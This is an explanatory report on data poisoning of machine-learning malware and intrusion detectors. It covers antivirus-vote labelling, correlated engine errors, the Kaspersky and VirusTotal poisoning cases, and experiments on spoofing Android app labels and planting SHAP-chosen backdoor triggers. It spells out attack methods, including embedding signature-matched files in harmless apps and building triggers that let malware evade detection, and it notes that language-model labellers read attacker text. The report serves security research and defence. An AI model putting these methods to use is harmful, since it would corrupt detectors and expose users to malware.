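# Data poisoning through automated labelling and meta-learning in machine-learning security systems

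## How security classifiers get their labels, and what data poisoning is

A security classifier is a program that sorts files, network traffic or messages into harmful and harmless. Many now rely on machine learning, in which engineers train the classifier on examples rather than writing the rules themselves. They collect a large number of examples, label each one with the correct answer (such as "malicious" or "benign"), and run a training program that finds which properties go with which label. Malware detectors, which examine software, and intrusion detectors, which examine network activity, often work this way.

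In a data poisoning attack, the attacker changes or adds to a security classifier's training data so that the trained model makes the errors the attacker wants. According to NIST (2025), the US standards institute, the first known case was in 2006, against a system that generated signatures for computer worms, and a case against spam filters followed in 2008. Training sets have since become too large for people to label, and other software now does much of the labelling. This gives attackers ways to poison the data without breaking into a system.

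### From an uploaded file to a verdict

Suppose somebody uploads a small Windows program to VirusTotal, a Google-owned service that scans files with about 70 antivirus products. The uploader may be a worried office worker, a software company testing its own product, or a criminal. VirusTotal (2021) reported more than two million users a month and more than a million file analyses a day in a brochure for its file feed. Subscribers to the feed receive the results as a live stream, with a link to download each file. People who build training sets use these files, as Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Weaponizing Ground Truth*, so a stranger's file can end up in a company's training data without anyone there asking for it.

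Next the file needs a label. *MH-1M* (2025), which describes a dataset of 1.34 million Android samples, explains that VirusTotal returns a list of verdicts, one per antivirus engine, rather than a single answer. Whoever builds the dataset therefore has to decide how many detections make a file malware. *MH-1M* recommends four or more. For *EMBER2024*, a dataset of 3.2 million files of six types, Joyce, Zak and colleagues (2025) required five detections from products with no known business or data-sharing ties to one another. They labelled a file benign only if no product flagged it in a re-scan at least 30 days after the first upload, and they discarded everything in between. An Android app with four detections would therefore be labelled malware under the *MH-1M* rule but discarded under the *EMBER2024* rule.

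A file's label can also depend on when it is scanned. Joyce and colleagues set apart 6,315 malicious files that no product had flagged at first; a builder who trusted the first day's scan would have labelled them all benign. The engines compute their verdicts from the file's content, which the outsider wrote, though the outsider does not write the label itself at this stage. Users can also vote and comment on whether a file is harmful, according to VirusTotal's *How it works*, but the labelling rule in *EMBER2024* counts only the engines' verdicts.

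Software then converts the file into features, a fixed list of numbers that represents it during training. *EMBER2024* uses 2,568 features for a Windows program, including its size, how often each byte value occurs, fields from its headers, matches for 76 text patterns and details of its digital signature. They are extracted without running the program, an approach called static analysis. Severi's (2024) doctoral thesis, *On the Robustness of Machine Learning Training in Security Sensitive Environments*, notes that many products on users' machines tend to use static analysis because they have so little time to classify a file. A file's author can change many of these numbers, but only in ways that keep the program working. The most constrained attacker in Severi's thesis, tested on an earlier version of the EMBER data, could alter 17 features.

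A training program then adjusts a model until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible. In *EMBER2024*, the model adds up the outputs of 500 small decision trees. Companies may also train on a smaller set of files that their own staff have vetted. Severi argues that security companies avoid risk, so they train their models themselves or at least control the software that does it. An outsider can therefore influence the model only through the data.

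The vendor then ships the finished model to customers. When a user downloads a new program, the product extracts the same features, computes a score, and blocks the program if the score passes a cutoff. An outsider can also supply this program, and if the vendor keeps the verdict as a label for the next round of training, the file enters the training data by a second route. For any security classifier, the question is therefore who can change a label or the data used to compute it, and whether anyone checks.

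### Why people do not label everything

Security companies detect too many malicious files for analysts to check each one by hand. Kaspersky's *The number of the year* (2025) reports that the company's systems detected an average of 500,000 malicious files a day between November 2024 and October 2025, 7% more than the year before. If an analyst needed only ten minutes for each file, checking them all would take about 83,000 hours of work a day, or more than 10,000 analysts on eight-hour shifts. Many of those files will be near copies of one another, but a person or a program has to identify the copies first.

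Harmless files need labels too. Severi estimates that satisfactory detection requires tens to hundreds of millions of labelled programs, chiefly because legitimate software is so varied. It includes custom programs, many versions of popular ones, and the same code put through different compilers. Companies can't give this work to untrained workers, because vetting an executable file takes an expert with special tools, whereas almost anyone can tell whether a photograph shows a dog.

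The work also never ends, because the data a model meets changes over time and its training goes out of date, a problem called concept drift. Joyce and colleagues trained a detector on 52 weeks of files and tested it on the following 12. It performed well on new versions of known malware families (groups of related malicious programs). They then tested it on a mixture of harmless files and 2,709 files from 75 families that were not in its training data. They measured the area under the precision-recall curve, a score that rewards finding malware and penalises false alarms, with 1 as perfect. The detector scored 0.90 on this mixture, compared with 0.997 on the ordinary test set. Some of that gap arose because malware was much rarer in the second mixture, but Joyce and colleagues also see it as a sign of a real weakness on new families. Drift also conflicts with careful labelling, because the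 longer a builder waits for antivirus verdicts to settle, the older the training data gets.

Four shortcuts reduce the need for human labels.

Weak supervision takes labels from sources that require little human effort but are individually unreliable, such as the votes of existing tools, or rules that an expert writes once and a computer applies to millions of items. The antivirus thresholds above are an example. In network security, a rule might label every connection to a blocklisted address as malicious. The labels reproduce the mistakes of the tools and rules, including any mistakes an outsider can cause.

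A pseudo-label is a label that a model assigns to unlabelled data and then trains on. A company might train a first detector on 10,000 vetted files, run it over a million unvetted ones, and add the files with very high or very low scores to the training set, using the detector's own answers as labels. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026) describes an experiment on a similar practice, in which a separate classifier labels malicious files that an attacker has disguised, and an updated detector trains on the result. If the classifier labels every disguised file correctly, the files help the new detector learn to recognise disguised malware, but if it labels every one incorrectly, the same files do as much harm as they can. Pseudo-labels can also go wrong without an attacker, when a model keeps training on its own mistakes and gets worse, which is known as self-poisoning.

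Language models are a newer source of labels. An engineer gives the model a log entry, an alert or a piece of code with an instruction to classify it, and stores the answer as a label. This method can label kinds of data for which no antivirus votes exist. However, the model receives the instruction and the text to be classified through the same channel, and the text may come from an attacker.

Meta-learning, also called learning to learn, trains a model on many small tasks so that it needs only a few labelled examples to learn a new one. It suits security because many threats are rare. Joyce and colleagues identified 6,787 malware families, of which 3,124 had five files or fewer. The training uses two loops, one inside the other.

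In a malware detector, one practice task might be to tell a particular known family from harmless programs. The inner loop takes a support set for that task alone, say five labelled files from the family and five harmless ones, and adjusts the model to fit them. The training program then tests the adjusted model on other files from the same task. The outer loop runs over hundreds of such tasks and uses the test results to improve the model's starting point, so that the next quick adjustment, for any family, leaves fewer errors. When an unknown family turns up, an analyst labels five of its files and only the inner loop has to run. This saves a lot of work, but it makes each label matter more, because one wrong label among five affects a fifth of the model's examples of the new family. Bad data in the practice tasks acts less directly, but it can affect the starting point for every task that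 follows.

In a fifth technique, active learning, people label only a few examples selected by the system. These are usually the ones closest to the model's dividing line between malicious and benign, where human judgement should help most. But because the selection depends on the model's scores, a person may never review a poisoned file that the model already scores confidently.

### What counts as poisoning

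*Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a company that wants to harm a rival. The company sends people large amounts of spam containing the rival's name. Their spam filters learn from these messages to associate the name with spam, and then move the rival's real messages to the spam folder. The company never accesses the filters directly, and every message it sends is one they should block.

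Unlike evasion, poisoning acts before or during training. In an evasion attack, the attacker alters an input to a trained model, for instance by changing a malicious program until its score falls below the cutoff. The model stays the same, so the attacker has to disguise each new program. Poisoning changes the model, and the effect lasts until someone retrains it on clean data.

Poisoning attacks have different aims. An availability attack lowers a model's overall accuracy until people can no longer rely on it. Ordinary performance monitoring usually detects it, because the attack is meant to make performance worse. A targeted attack, as in the spam example, changes the verdict on chosen inputs without affecting the rest. A backdoor is a planted rule that makes the model err whenever an input contains a chosen pattern, called the trigger. NIST observes that a backdoor requires more of the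 attacker, who must influence the training data to plant the rule and later add the trigger to the inputs meant to benefit from it. Malware authors can easily add the trigger because the inputs are their own programs.

*Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) also sorts attacks by what they alter. A label-only attack changes only the labels. A clean-label attack modifies the examples but leaves every label correct, so an expert who checked the labels would find nothing to correct. Other attacks, including most backdoor attacks, change both. The two ways of sorting overlap, so a backdoor attack can also be a clean-label attack, though according to NIST it then usually needs more poisoned examples.

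Security data does not always fit this scheme. An attacker can alter a harmless file until automatic labellers mark it malicious, which is called label spoofing. Yang and colleagues changed real VirusTotal verdicts this way in 2026. The attacker changes only the file, as in a clean-label attack, but the label ends up wrong, as in a label-only attack. Severi, whose backdoor attacks on malware detectors use clean labels, reasoned that an attacker could not control labels that several independent antivirus engines produce. That is true of editing the labels directly, but when software computes a label from a file, an attacker who controls the file can also control the label.

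### The attacker's problem and the defender's

Researchers often write poisoning as two optimisation problems, one nested in the other. Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, a survey of more than 100 papers, give a general form for availability attacks. In slightly simplified notation:

> choose δ from Δ so as to maximise L(V, θ\*),
>
> where θ\* is the θ that minimises ℒ(D ∪ P(δ), θ).

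D is the clean training data, and P(δ) is the attacker's examples after the changes δ. Δ is the set of changes the attacker can make. It can, for instance, exclude label changes or changes that stop a program from running. θ stands for the numbers in the model that training adjusts. V is a set of clean examples kept out of training to represent the data the model will be used on later. L measures error on V, and ℒ measures error on the training data.

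The lower line is the defender's ordinary training, which finds the model with the smallest error on all the training data, clean and poisoned together, since the defender does not know which is which. The upper line is the attacker's choice, which relies on the defender training this way and picks, from all the permitted poison, the kind that gives the resulting model the largest error on clean data.

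A toy detector shows why the attacker's problem contains the defender's training problem. The detector gives each program a suspicion score from 0 to 10 and puts its cutoff halfway between the average scores of the benign and malicious training files. With benign files at 1, 2 and 3 and malicious files at 7, 8 and 9, the averages are 2 and 8 and the cutoff is 5. Suppose an attacker adds three files labelled "benign" to the training set. If they each score 8, the benign average rises to 5 and the cutoff to 6.5. If they each score 10, the average rises to 6 and the cutoff to 7, so malware scoring 6.8 gets through, which it would not have done with the cutoff at 6.5. To compare these two options, the attacker had to work through the defender's training once for each. Three poisoned files in nine is a far larger share than anyone could expect to supply to a real detector.

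For a real model, each of those trials may mean training on millions of files, so finding an exact solution is usually impractical. Even the restricted problem of choosing which labels to flip is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves it efficiently in every case, so attackers use approximations. Attackers also seldom know the defender's data or model, so they usually train a substitute model on similar data and design the poison against that, hoping it will also work on the defender's model. Cinà and colleagues report that it often does. They are more doubtful about clean-label availability attacks on large neural networks, because the published versions assume the attacker can alter a large part of the training set.

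In a targeted attack, the attacker instead minimises L(V, θ\*) + L(Vₜ, θ\*), where Vₜ holds the chosen inputs labelled with the answers the attacker wants. Minimising the first term keeps the model accurate on everything else, so that nobody grows suspicious, and minimising the second makes the model misclassify the chosen inputs. For a backdoor, Vₜ contains inputs with the trigger added. In both cases the attacker, like the defender, wants the model to be accurate on ordinary data, so a good score on an ordinary test is no evidence against either attack.

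### Why one false alarm in a hundred is too many

An attack's damage depends on how people measure the detector. The true positive rate is the share of malicious items that the detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of benign items that it flags. If 10 of 10,000 programs are malicious and a detector flags nine of them, its true positive rate is 90%. With a false positive rate of 1%, it also flags about 100 of the 9,990 benign programs, so only one alarm in twelve is correct. With a false positive rate of 0.1%, there are about ten false alarms, and roughly half of all alarms are correct.

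The effect comes from the rarity of malware, which people tend to overlook. Stefan Axelsson described this base-rate fallacy for intrusion detection in 2000. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, complains that the field still overlooks it, and reports that most machine-learning methods had false alarm rates of about one in a hundred, with a rare exception at one in a thousand. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) reports that a detector for malicious system commands produced far more false alarms than expected, and attributes the excess to the same base-rate problem.

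Raising a detector's cutoff reduces false alarms but misses more malware, so a true positive rate means little without the corresponding false positive rate. The benchmark detector of Joyce and colleagues, for instance, found 94.48% of the malware in its test set at a false positive rate of 1%, but they add that many detection tasks call for rates below 0.1%. *A Survey of Machine Learning Methods and Challenges for Windows Malware Classification* (2020) found no agreed limit, though most of the work that took the issue seriously reached rates between 1% and 0.1%. The survey notes that an antivirus product that keeps stopping legitimate programs aggravates its users, who may end up without protection however accurate the product is. The balance can shift where trained analysts review the alarms. The builders of the command detector, for example, preferred to give their analysts more false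 alarms than to risk missing an attack.

Because of these thresholds, an attacker needs to do less than overall accuracy would suggest. Poisoning that raises a detector's false positive rate from 0.1% to 1% lowers its accuracy by less than one percentage point in the example above, but multiplies the false alarms by ten. A targeted attack may not visibly change either rate. If the poisoned model misclassifies only one program, a test on 10,000 others will not reveal the error.

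## Labels from antivirus votes

Labelling files by a vote of many antivirus engines protects a dataset against the mistakes of any single engine, but only if the engines make different mistakes. An outsider who can cause many engines to misclassify the same file can decide its label.

### From dozens of verdicts to one label

According to *Measuring and Explaining the Effects of Android App Transformations* (2025), each engine's entry in a VirusTotal report lists the engine's name, version, last update and detection method, the type of verdict, and the name the engine assigns to the malware. The number of entries varies with the date and the file.

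Antivirus engines rarely give a file the same name. In an example from *RawMal-TF* (2025), which describes a malware dataset, one engine calls a file Trojan.Zbot, another Win32/Zbot.B and another Malware.Generic. Dataset builders who also want the malware family often use a program called AVClass to reduce these names to a common one. For the basic label, builders ignore the names and label a file as malware if the number of detections, M, is at least a threshold, t.

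Researchers have mostly chosen the threshold t by habit. *Measuring and Modeling the Label Dynamics of Online Anti-Malware Engines* (Zhu, Shi and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 115 papers that used VirusTotal. Fifty of them used a threshold of one detection, nine used two to four, and fifteen used five or more. In ten papers, the researchers trusted only a few engines they considered reputable, but they gave no clear criterion for choosing them, and the choice varied between papers.

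Zhu and colleagues had 65 engines re-scan 14,423 Windows programs every day for over a year. When one engine's vote was enough to label a file as malware, 41.6% of the files changed label during that time. With a threshold of two votes, only 3.1% did. A stable label can still be wrong. *MH-1M* uses a threshold of four, chosen by labelling the data in several ways, training a model on each version and comparing the models' performance. If the test labels come from the same votes, though, this method favours labels that a model can easily predict, whether or not they are correct.

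A short calculation shows why builders like thresholds. Suppose 62 engines each flag 1% of harmless files by mistake, and that they do so independently. The chance that at least t of them flag the same harmless file is

> P(M ≥ t) = Σ C(62, k) × 0.01ᵏ × 0.99⁶²⁻ᵏ, summed over k from t to 62,

where C(62, k) is the number of ways to pick k engines out of 62. With t = 1, the builder would mislabel 46% of harmless files. The figure falls to 13% with t = 2, to 0.35% with t = 4, and to 0.04%, or one file in 2,500, with t = 5. Asking for four more detections cuts the errors more than a thousandfold. A very high threshold has its own cost, because many engines miss new malware.

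### When engines err together

The formula multiplies the engines' error rates together, which is valid only if the engines make mistakes independently. Suppose six of the 62 engines run on the same licensed technology and always return the same verdict. Whenever that technology wrongly flags a harmless file, all six engines flag it and the file passes a threshold of five. The builder then mislabels about 1% of harmless files, 25 times as many as before, so the vote is hardly more reliable than a single engine.

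Zhu and colleagues found a group of six antivirus products whose day-by-day verdicts were nearly identical on about 98% of the files. They also looked for influence by counting how often one engine changed its verdict within a week of another engine making the same change. This was widespread, and some engines followed others much more than the rest did. Zhu and colleagues point out that this does not prove copying, because two companies may react to the same outside blacklist at different speeds.

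Dataset builders can avoid counting engines with known ties as separate votes, as Joyce and colleagues did for *EMBER2024*, but it is unclear how much of the problem this removes. *Rank-1 Similarity Matrix Decomposition For Modeling Changes in Antivirus Consensus Through Time* (Joyce, Raff and Nicholas, 2022) measured how often each pair of 93 engines agreed, using 25 million VirusTotal reports from 2006 to 2016. If direct ties such as licensing and copying explained the agreement, a few simple patterns should have accounted for most of it. Each pattern assigns every engine a number, and the product of two engines' numbers is the pattern's contribution to their agreement. These patterns explained less than the researchers had expected, and the relationships between engines changed a lot over the decade. The researchers recommend weighting each engine's vote and adjusting the weights over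 time.

Unrelated engines can also make the same mistakes if they all treat the same property of a file as a sign of malware. Zhu and colleagues tested this with obfuscation, which scrambles a program's code to make it hard to read. Malware authors use it to avoid detection, and legitimate companies use it to prevent copying. The researchers made 80 files by obfuscating two harmless programs, a text editor and a sorting program. About three quarters of the engines flagged at least some of these files, and about a quarter flagged more than 70% of them. Hardly any engine flagged a separate set of 156 harmless programs without obfuscation. When the researchers mixed the 80 files with obfuscated ransomware, they needed a threshold between 45 and 55 engines to find half of the malware while keeping 95% of the "malicious" labels correct. The test covered only ransomware and two harmless programs,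 so results might differ for other files.

Signatures can cause the same kind of shared error more reliably. A signature is a pattern that antivirus companies take from known malware, such as a distinctive string or a cryptographic hash (a short code that identifies an exact file). If 13 companies have a signature for the same malicious file and somebody puts that file inside a harmless program, all 13 engines may flag the program. The builder then sees 13 votes that all result from the same embedded file. If each engine independently made errors on 1% of harmless files, a harmless file would get 13 or more wrong votes from the 62 engines about once in 20 trillion cases.

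### Copied detections and doctored files

Antivirus companies knew by 2010 that a false detection could spread from one company to others. A German computer magazine had created a harmless file, asked Kaspersky to add a false detection for it, and uploaded it to VirusTotal. Some months later, more than 20 engines flagged it. Kaspersky then repeated the test with 20 harmless files of its own, as Securelist's *On the way to better testing* (2010) describes. It added false detections for ten of them and uploaded all 20 to VirusTotal over several days. After ten days, other companies were flagging all ten files with false detections, and up to 14 companies flagged the same file.

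Kaspersky blamed cheap product tests. Magazines wanted tests on hundreds of thousands of files, more than the testers could check, so the testers relied partly on other scanners' detections. A company could then lose points for correctly not flagging a harmless file that its rivals had flagged, which gave companies a reason to copy one another's detections.

The experiment was too loosely controlled to show how much copying took place. Kaspersky conceded that some detections probably came from aggressive heuristics, the rules of thumb engines apply to unfamiliar files. Its rival ESET noted in WeLiveSecurity's *Kaspersky Virus Total and unacceptable shortcuts* (2010) that several companies had flagged only one or two of the files. Kaspersky also gave no figures for the ten files it had not falsely flagged, which would have shown how many flags such files received without a Kaspersky detection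 to copy.

Boris Sharov, the head of another Russian antivirus company, Dr.Web, described a similar test to KrebsOnSecurity (2015). Dr.Web sent a testing laboratory two slightly modified harmless files and said that they were harmless. Seven products flagged the files at first, and half of the products did a week later, although Dr.Web had never flagged them. According to Securelist, Hispasec, which ran VirusTotal in 2010, had never endorsed using the service to validate samples.

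In August 2015 Reuters reported a much more serious allegation from two anonymous former employees, who said Kaspersky had secretly tricked rivals into flagging harmless files for more than ten years, mostly between 2009 and 2013. They said one motive was that co-founder Eugene Kaspersky thought smaller companies were copying its work. Engineers allegedly added malicious code to copies of common software and sent the copies to VirusTotal anonymously. Rival engines flagged the altered copy, and also flagged the original if the two were similar enough.

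Kaspersky Lab (2015) called the accusations false. It said that the 2010 experiment was a single test that it had made public, and that its own products had made false detections in 2012 because of bad files from an unknown party. Sharov, though a competitor, was not convinced by the accusations either.

There is better evidence that somebody sent such files. Dennis Batchelder, Microsoft's antimalware research director, told Reuters that in March 2013 Microsoft's antivirus program quarantined harmless printer code on customers' computers. The code closely resembled a doctored copy that Microsoft had already ruled malicious. Over the following months, his team found thousands of good files that someone had altered to look bad. A former chief technology officer of the antivirus company AVG said waves of bad samples arrived about four times a year for about four years, ending in early 2013.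 Reuters had no evidence linking Kaspersky to the printer case, and by 2015 the industry had not identified the culprit. Security executives told Reuters that false detections had become much less of a problem, partly because companies had stopped accepting each other's verdicts without checking.

A later case involved broken copies of real malware. MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, lists it as "VirusTotal Poisoning" and gives its date only as 2020. Researchers at the security company McAfee noticed an unusual rise in reports of one family of ransomware, which locks up files for payment. Somebody had submitted many samples to a popular virus-sharing platform within a short time. The samples had the same compilation time, equivalent text strings, and code that was 74% to 98% similar. McAfee concluded that somebody had used a code-rewriting tool to make mutants of one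 original file. Most of the mutants would not run, but several antivirus companies still classified them as part of the ransomware family.

The ATLAS entry also states that the mutants poisoned the data that machine-learning models used to recognise this family, but it names no affected model, reports no change in any detector's error rate, and cites no published investigation. It lists the actor as unknown. The person may have wanted to corrupt training data, but may equally have been testing whether rewritten ransomware would escape detection. AVID's *VirusTotal Poisoning* (2023), an entry in another database, repeats the ATLAS description almost word for word and so adds no independent support. If McAfee's account is right, the case shows that many engines can label a file by the code it contains even when the file can do no harm, but any damage to a trained detector is still only inferred.

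### Spoofing the label of a harmless app

In *Trust under siege*, Lan, Demetrio and colleagues (2026) tested whether an outsider can reliably get a harmless file labelled as malware, which they call label spoofing, and how such labels affect a detector. They believe they are the first to analyse label spoofing. The doctored files at Microsoft look like an earlier use of the same trick, but nobody reported their effect on a trained model.

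The attacker starts with a harmless Android app and a small malicious file that many antivirus engines already recognise. Lan and colleagues used files that more than 20 engines detected and that AVClass could assign to a definite malware family. They chose file types common in ordinary apps, so that an analyst would be less likely to notice them. They then placed the file in a part of the app that common feature-extraction programs do not read. The altered app did nothing harmful and was typically only 1.4% larger.

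When the attacker uploads this app to VirusTotal, the engines match the file inside it to their signatures and flag the whole app. They have correctly detected a known malicious file, but a dataset builder may wrongly take the detections to mean that the app itself behaves maliciously. The builder's software then extracts the app's features, which are identical to those of the harmless original, and labels them "malicious". Because these features don't reflect the file that triggered the label, a model trained on this example can only learn to associate ordinary features with malware.

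Lan and colleagues uploaded 160 altered apps to VirusTotal, and the engines flagged every one. An average of 13 of the 62 engines detected each app, with a standard deviation of two. AVClass consistently assigned the apps to the family of the file inside them, so an attacker can also choose the family label.

Adding a file to an app means unpacking the app, repacking it and signing it with a new certificate, and any of these steps might trigger a detection. To check this, the researchers repackaged 20,284 harmless apps without adding a malicious file and uploaded those too. No engine flagged any of them, so the added file must have caused the detections.

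Thirteen detections are well above the threshold of four in *MH-1M*. They would probably also meet the *EMBER2024* requirement of five unrelated engines, but Lan and colleagues do not report how many of the 13 were unrelated. The experiment also does not show whether the detections would have lasted until a later re-scan. The researchers had marked each upload as synthetic malware made for research, and VirusTotal deleted the files at their request.

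The researchers also tried the attack on antivirus apps for phones. They cut the internet connection to keep the files from reaching the antivirus companies, and nine of the 14 products could still scan. They managed to install 19,067 altered apps, and at least one product flagged each of them. The average detection rate was lower than on VirusTotal, probably because phone products store fewer signatures and look up the rest online.

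### What the wrong labels do to a detector

Lan and colleagues simulated the poisoning step by taking harmless apps already in their training data and changing the labels to "malicious", because uploading thousands more altered apps could have contaminated other people's datasets. None of the spoofed labels in the poisoning experiments came from VirusTotal. This is a fair substitute for training purposes because the altered apps have the same features as the originals, but it does not show how many altered apps a dataset builder would actually collect.

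The dataset contained 20,769 harmless apps and 20,329 malicious ones from 196 families. The researchers trained on 80% of it, tested on the rest, and repeated this ten times with different splits. They described the apps with three existing sets of features:

- Drebin lists an app's permissions, the system functions it calls and the network addresses it contains.
- MaMaDroid records how often one kind of function call follows another.
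- MalScan maps which functions call each other and measures how central each one is.

With Drebin, they trained boosted decision trees, a neural network and a linear support vector machine, which gives each feature a weight and adds up the weights. With the other two, they trained a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees.

The researchers began with an availability attack. The next table gives the detectors' false positive rates when the researchers set the cutoffs to catch 95% of malware for the Drebin models and 90% for the other two. The columns show the percentage of the whole training set with spoofed labels, so 1% is 328 apps.

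| Detector | 0% | 1% | 2% | 5% | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin, linear | 1.7% | 2.2% | 2.4% | 3.6% | 6.0% | 12.0% |
| Drebin, boosted trees | 0.6% | 0.7% | 0.8% | 1.0% | 1.4% | 3.0% |
| Drebin, neural network | 2.1% | 2.8% | 3.7% | 6.9% | 11.1% | 13.9% |
| MaMaDroid, random forest | 1.9% | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.1% | 2.3% | 2.9% |
| MalScan, random forest | 1.2% | 1.2% | 1.2% | 1.3% | 1.6% | 2.6% |

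With 5% of the training set poisoned, the neural network would wrongly flag 690 of 10,000 harmless apps instead of 210, and the boosted trees would flag 100 instead of 60. The two random forests barely change.

A company can instead raise the cutoff to keep the false positive rate steady. The following table shows the true positive rate that remains when the false positive rate is held at 0.1%.

| Detector | 0% | 1% | 2% | 5% | 10% | 20% |
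|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin, linear | 60.1% | 56.9% | 55.1% | 48.1% | 39.7% | 23.4% |
| Drebin, boosted trees | 85.2% | 83.9% | 81.9% | 78.1% | 76.8% | 71.8% |
| Drebin, neural network | 54.9% | 43.3% | 29.2% | 14.7% | 6.2% | 7.9% |
| MaMaDroid, random forest | 60.0% | 56.4% | 56.0% | 53.0% | 50.1% | 40.8% |
| MalScan, random forest | 67.8% | 66.0% | 66.4% | 67.0% | 62.8% | 56.2% |

Lan and colleagues write that poisoning as little as 1% of samples causes a denial of service in various models, but their figures support this only for the neural network, which loses almost 12 percentage points. The other four detectors lose between one and four points. At a false positive rate of 1%, the neural network loses two points when 1% of the training set is poisoned, and every other detector loses one point or less.

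The figures at a 0.1% false positive rate are also uncertain. Each test set held about 4,150 harmless apps, so that rate amounts to four false alarms, and a few unusual apps can shift the result. The neural network's true positive rate had a standard deviation of 13.5 points across the ten runs, more than the loss from 1% poisoning. A smaller experiment with 800 training apps produced a larger drop, from 66.8% to 46.4%, after only eight spoofed labels, but its test sets held about 100 harmless apps, too few to measure a rate of 0.1%. The damage at 5% poisoning and above is much clearer, at least for the linear model and the neural network.

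Whether an attacker could supply that much poison depends on how the builder collects files. For *EMBER2024*, Joyce and colleagues drew 2,000 malicious and 2,000 benign Android apps at random each week from the files new to VirusTotal. As a rough guide, an attacker who wanted to poison 1% of the Android training data would need 40 of those 4,000 apps, all in the malicious half. The altered apps would have to make up about 2% of the new Android apps that qualified as malware every week for a year. That seems possible for a determined attacker with automated tools, but poisoning 10% or 20% would take a far larger share.

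### Making a detector flag one chosen app

A targeted attack needs far fewer files. Here the attacker wants a detector to flag a particular harmless app, which could hurt the developer's reputation and sales. The attacker makes slightly different copies of the app and spoofs their labels, so the training set contains several near-copies labelled "malicious". The model may then learn to flag the original app, even though the attacker has not changed it.

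Lan and colleagues targeted TikTok. They again simulated the attack, this time generating the copies directly as lists of features. Each copy for Drebin had one extra feature, and each copy for the other two detectors had one altered number. Five copies made up 0.015% of the training set. The table shows how often the detector flagged the genuine TikTok app across repeated runs.

| Detector | 5 copies, 1% false positives | 5 copies, 0.1% false positives | 100 copies, 0.1% false positives |
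|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin, linear | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Drebin, boosted trees | 100% | 0% | 80% |
| Drebin, neural network | 80% | 60% | 30% |
| MaMaDroid, random forest | 100% | 90% | 100% |
| MalScan, random forest | 100% | 80% | 100% |

Without poisoning, no detector flagged the app. At a false positive rate of 1%, five copies were nearly always enough to get it flagged, and the share of malware that the detectors caught changed by about one percentage point or less.

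The stricter cutoff, a false positive rate of 0.1%, makes a large difference to the Drebin detectors. The linear model never flagged TikTok, even with 1,000 copies. The boosted trees needed 500 copies to flag it every time, and the neural network's results rose and fell without a clear pattern. Lan and colleagues suggest that the attack requires a model to learn both the usual classification and an exception for one app, and that boosted trees are flexible enough to do so. Since many security products need false positive rates of 0.1% or lower, the result for five copies matters most for detectors like the two random forests.

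All of these results concern one very well-known app, and the copies never existed as working programs. Working copies would face some obstacles, since altering an app invalidates its digital signature and some apps check themselves for tampering. *EMBER2024* also discarded near-duplicates of files already selected from the same week, which would probably remove most of a batch of almost identical copies. Datasets built without this step would have less protection. Lan and colleagues tried a filter that removes files whose labels differ from those of similar files, but it did not reliably stop the attack because each copy's nearest neighbours were mostly other copies with the same wrong label.

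## Backdoors planted through files alone or through labels alone

A label-spoofing attacker needs antivirus engines to mislabel a harmless file. An attacker can plant a backdoor even when every label is correct, by supplying carefully altered files, or can leave every file untouched and change only some of the labels. Researchers have demonstrated the file attack on malware detectors, but the label attack only on image classifiers.

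### Harmless programs that carry a trigger

Severi, Meyer and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers*, planted backdoors in malware detectors through files alone. The trigger is a combination of feature values, such as a certain file size together with certain version numbers. The attacker alters harmless programs until they have these values, then uploads them to a service such as VirusTotal, where antivirus engines correctly label them benign. When a company trains its detector on these programs, the detector learns to treat the combination as a sign that a program is harmless. The attacker then builds the same values into new malware so that the detector will let it through.

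Severi and colleagues used a version of the EMBER data with 2,351 features, so finding a good trigger by guesswork would take a long time. They instead used SHAP, a method for explaining a model's decisions. For each file, SHAP divides the model's score among the features. A positive share pushes the file towards "malicious" and a negative share pushes it towards "benign". The sum of the absolute values of a feature's shares over all the files shows the attacker how much that feature influences the model.

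The attacker then needs a value for each chosen feature, and considers only values that occur in real harmless files. One option is the rarest value, because few other files with that value compete with the poisoned ones during training. Another is the value v with the lowest

> 1/c(v) + Σ |S(v)|,

where c(v) is the number of files with that value and S(v) is the feature's SHAP share in each of them. The first term favours common values. The second favours values that the model doesn't firmly associate with either label, so that a small number of poisoned files can tip the balance.

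A stealthier method builds the trigger one feature at a time. It picks the feature that points most strongly to "benign", then a common value of that feature that also points strongly to "benign". It discards every file without that value and repeats the search among the rest. Hundreds or thousands of real harmless programs usually already contain the finished combination, so the poisoned files do not stand out.

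The researchers trained on 600,000 Windows programs, half of them malicious, and tested on another 200,000. The next table gives results for a detector made of boosted decision trees, with trigger values chosen by the formula above. The success rate is the share of malware that the clean detector catches but the backdoored one lets through when the malware carries the trigger. The columns show the poisoned share of the training set, so 1% is 6,000 files.

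| Features in the trigger | 0.25% | 0.5% | 1% | 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 34.1% | 44.1% | 59.7% | 79.9% |
| 8 | 69.1% | 89.9% | 97.2% | over 99.9% |
| 16 | 97.5% | 99.0% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The false positive rate rose from 1.12% to 1.21% at most, and overall accuracy hardly changed.

A neural network trained on the same features was harder to attack. With 1% poisoning, the stealthy method succeeded 89% of the time with 16 features and 95% of the time with 32. Adding more poison did not always raise the success rate. When Severi used 16 features and the formula, the rate fell from 79% to 46% as the poisoned share rose from 0.5% to 2%.

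### When the programs have to work

The results above assume an attacker who can set any feature to any value found in real data. This is seldom possible in a working program. All but 35 of the 2,351 features come from hashing, which mixes many properties of a file into a fixed list of numbers that are hard to control. Some of the other 35 depend on one another. That left Severi and colleagues with 17 features they could set in almost any Windows program.

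With only those 17 features, the attack was much weaker. In the runs used to test defences, with 1% poisoning, the trigger chosen by the formula succeeded against the boosted trees 44% of the time, and the stealthy trigger 17% of the time. The best result against the neural network was 59%. This is a large drop from 97%, though Severi and colleagues call the loss slight. They could make up for it on the boosted trees by doubling the poison to 2%.

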